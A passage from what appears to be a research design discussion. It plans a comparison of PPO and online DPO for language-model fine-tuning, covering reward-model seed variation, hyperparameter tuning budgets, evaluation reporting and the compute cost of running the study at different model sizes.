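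Reward model training also needs to be repeated with different seeds. Two datasets, two sizes and three seeds make 12 reward models, each of which would train four policies. An unusually good or bad reward model would not bias the comparison between PPO and online DPO, or between the two sets of prompts, because it would affect both sides equally. But it could distort the estimated effects of the preference data and the reward model's size. If variation between reward models added a further standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error for those two effects would rise from 0.17 to about 0.39. A study that trained each reward model only once could not measure this variation.

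Before the main runs, the researchers would tune each pairing of algorithm and dataset separately. Trying nine settings on each of the four pairings, with each trial lasting 30% of a full run, would take about as much compute as 11 full runs. They should choose the settings using different tests from those they report, and publish scores for each ability as well as the average. For chat, they could report the raw and length-controlled win rates and the average length of the answers, and ask people to judge a sample.

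The cost depends largely on the size of the model. At 1.5 billion parameters, 48 runs as long as Li's GRPO runs would take about 134 GPU-hours and cost around $400. But Mahadik and colleagues found that settings that ranked well at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters tended to rank badly at 4 billion and above, so the settings that do best in a cheap study could be wrong for larger models. The 2024 study's runs used 13 billion parameters and took three days each, so 48 of them would occupy the same cluster for almost five months. A second base model would double that time, but it would be worth including because mixed prompts barely affected Llama 2 and badly damaged Llama 3.
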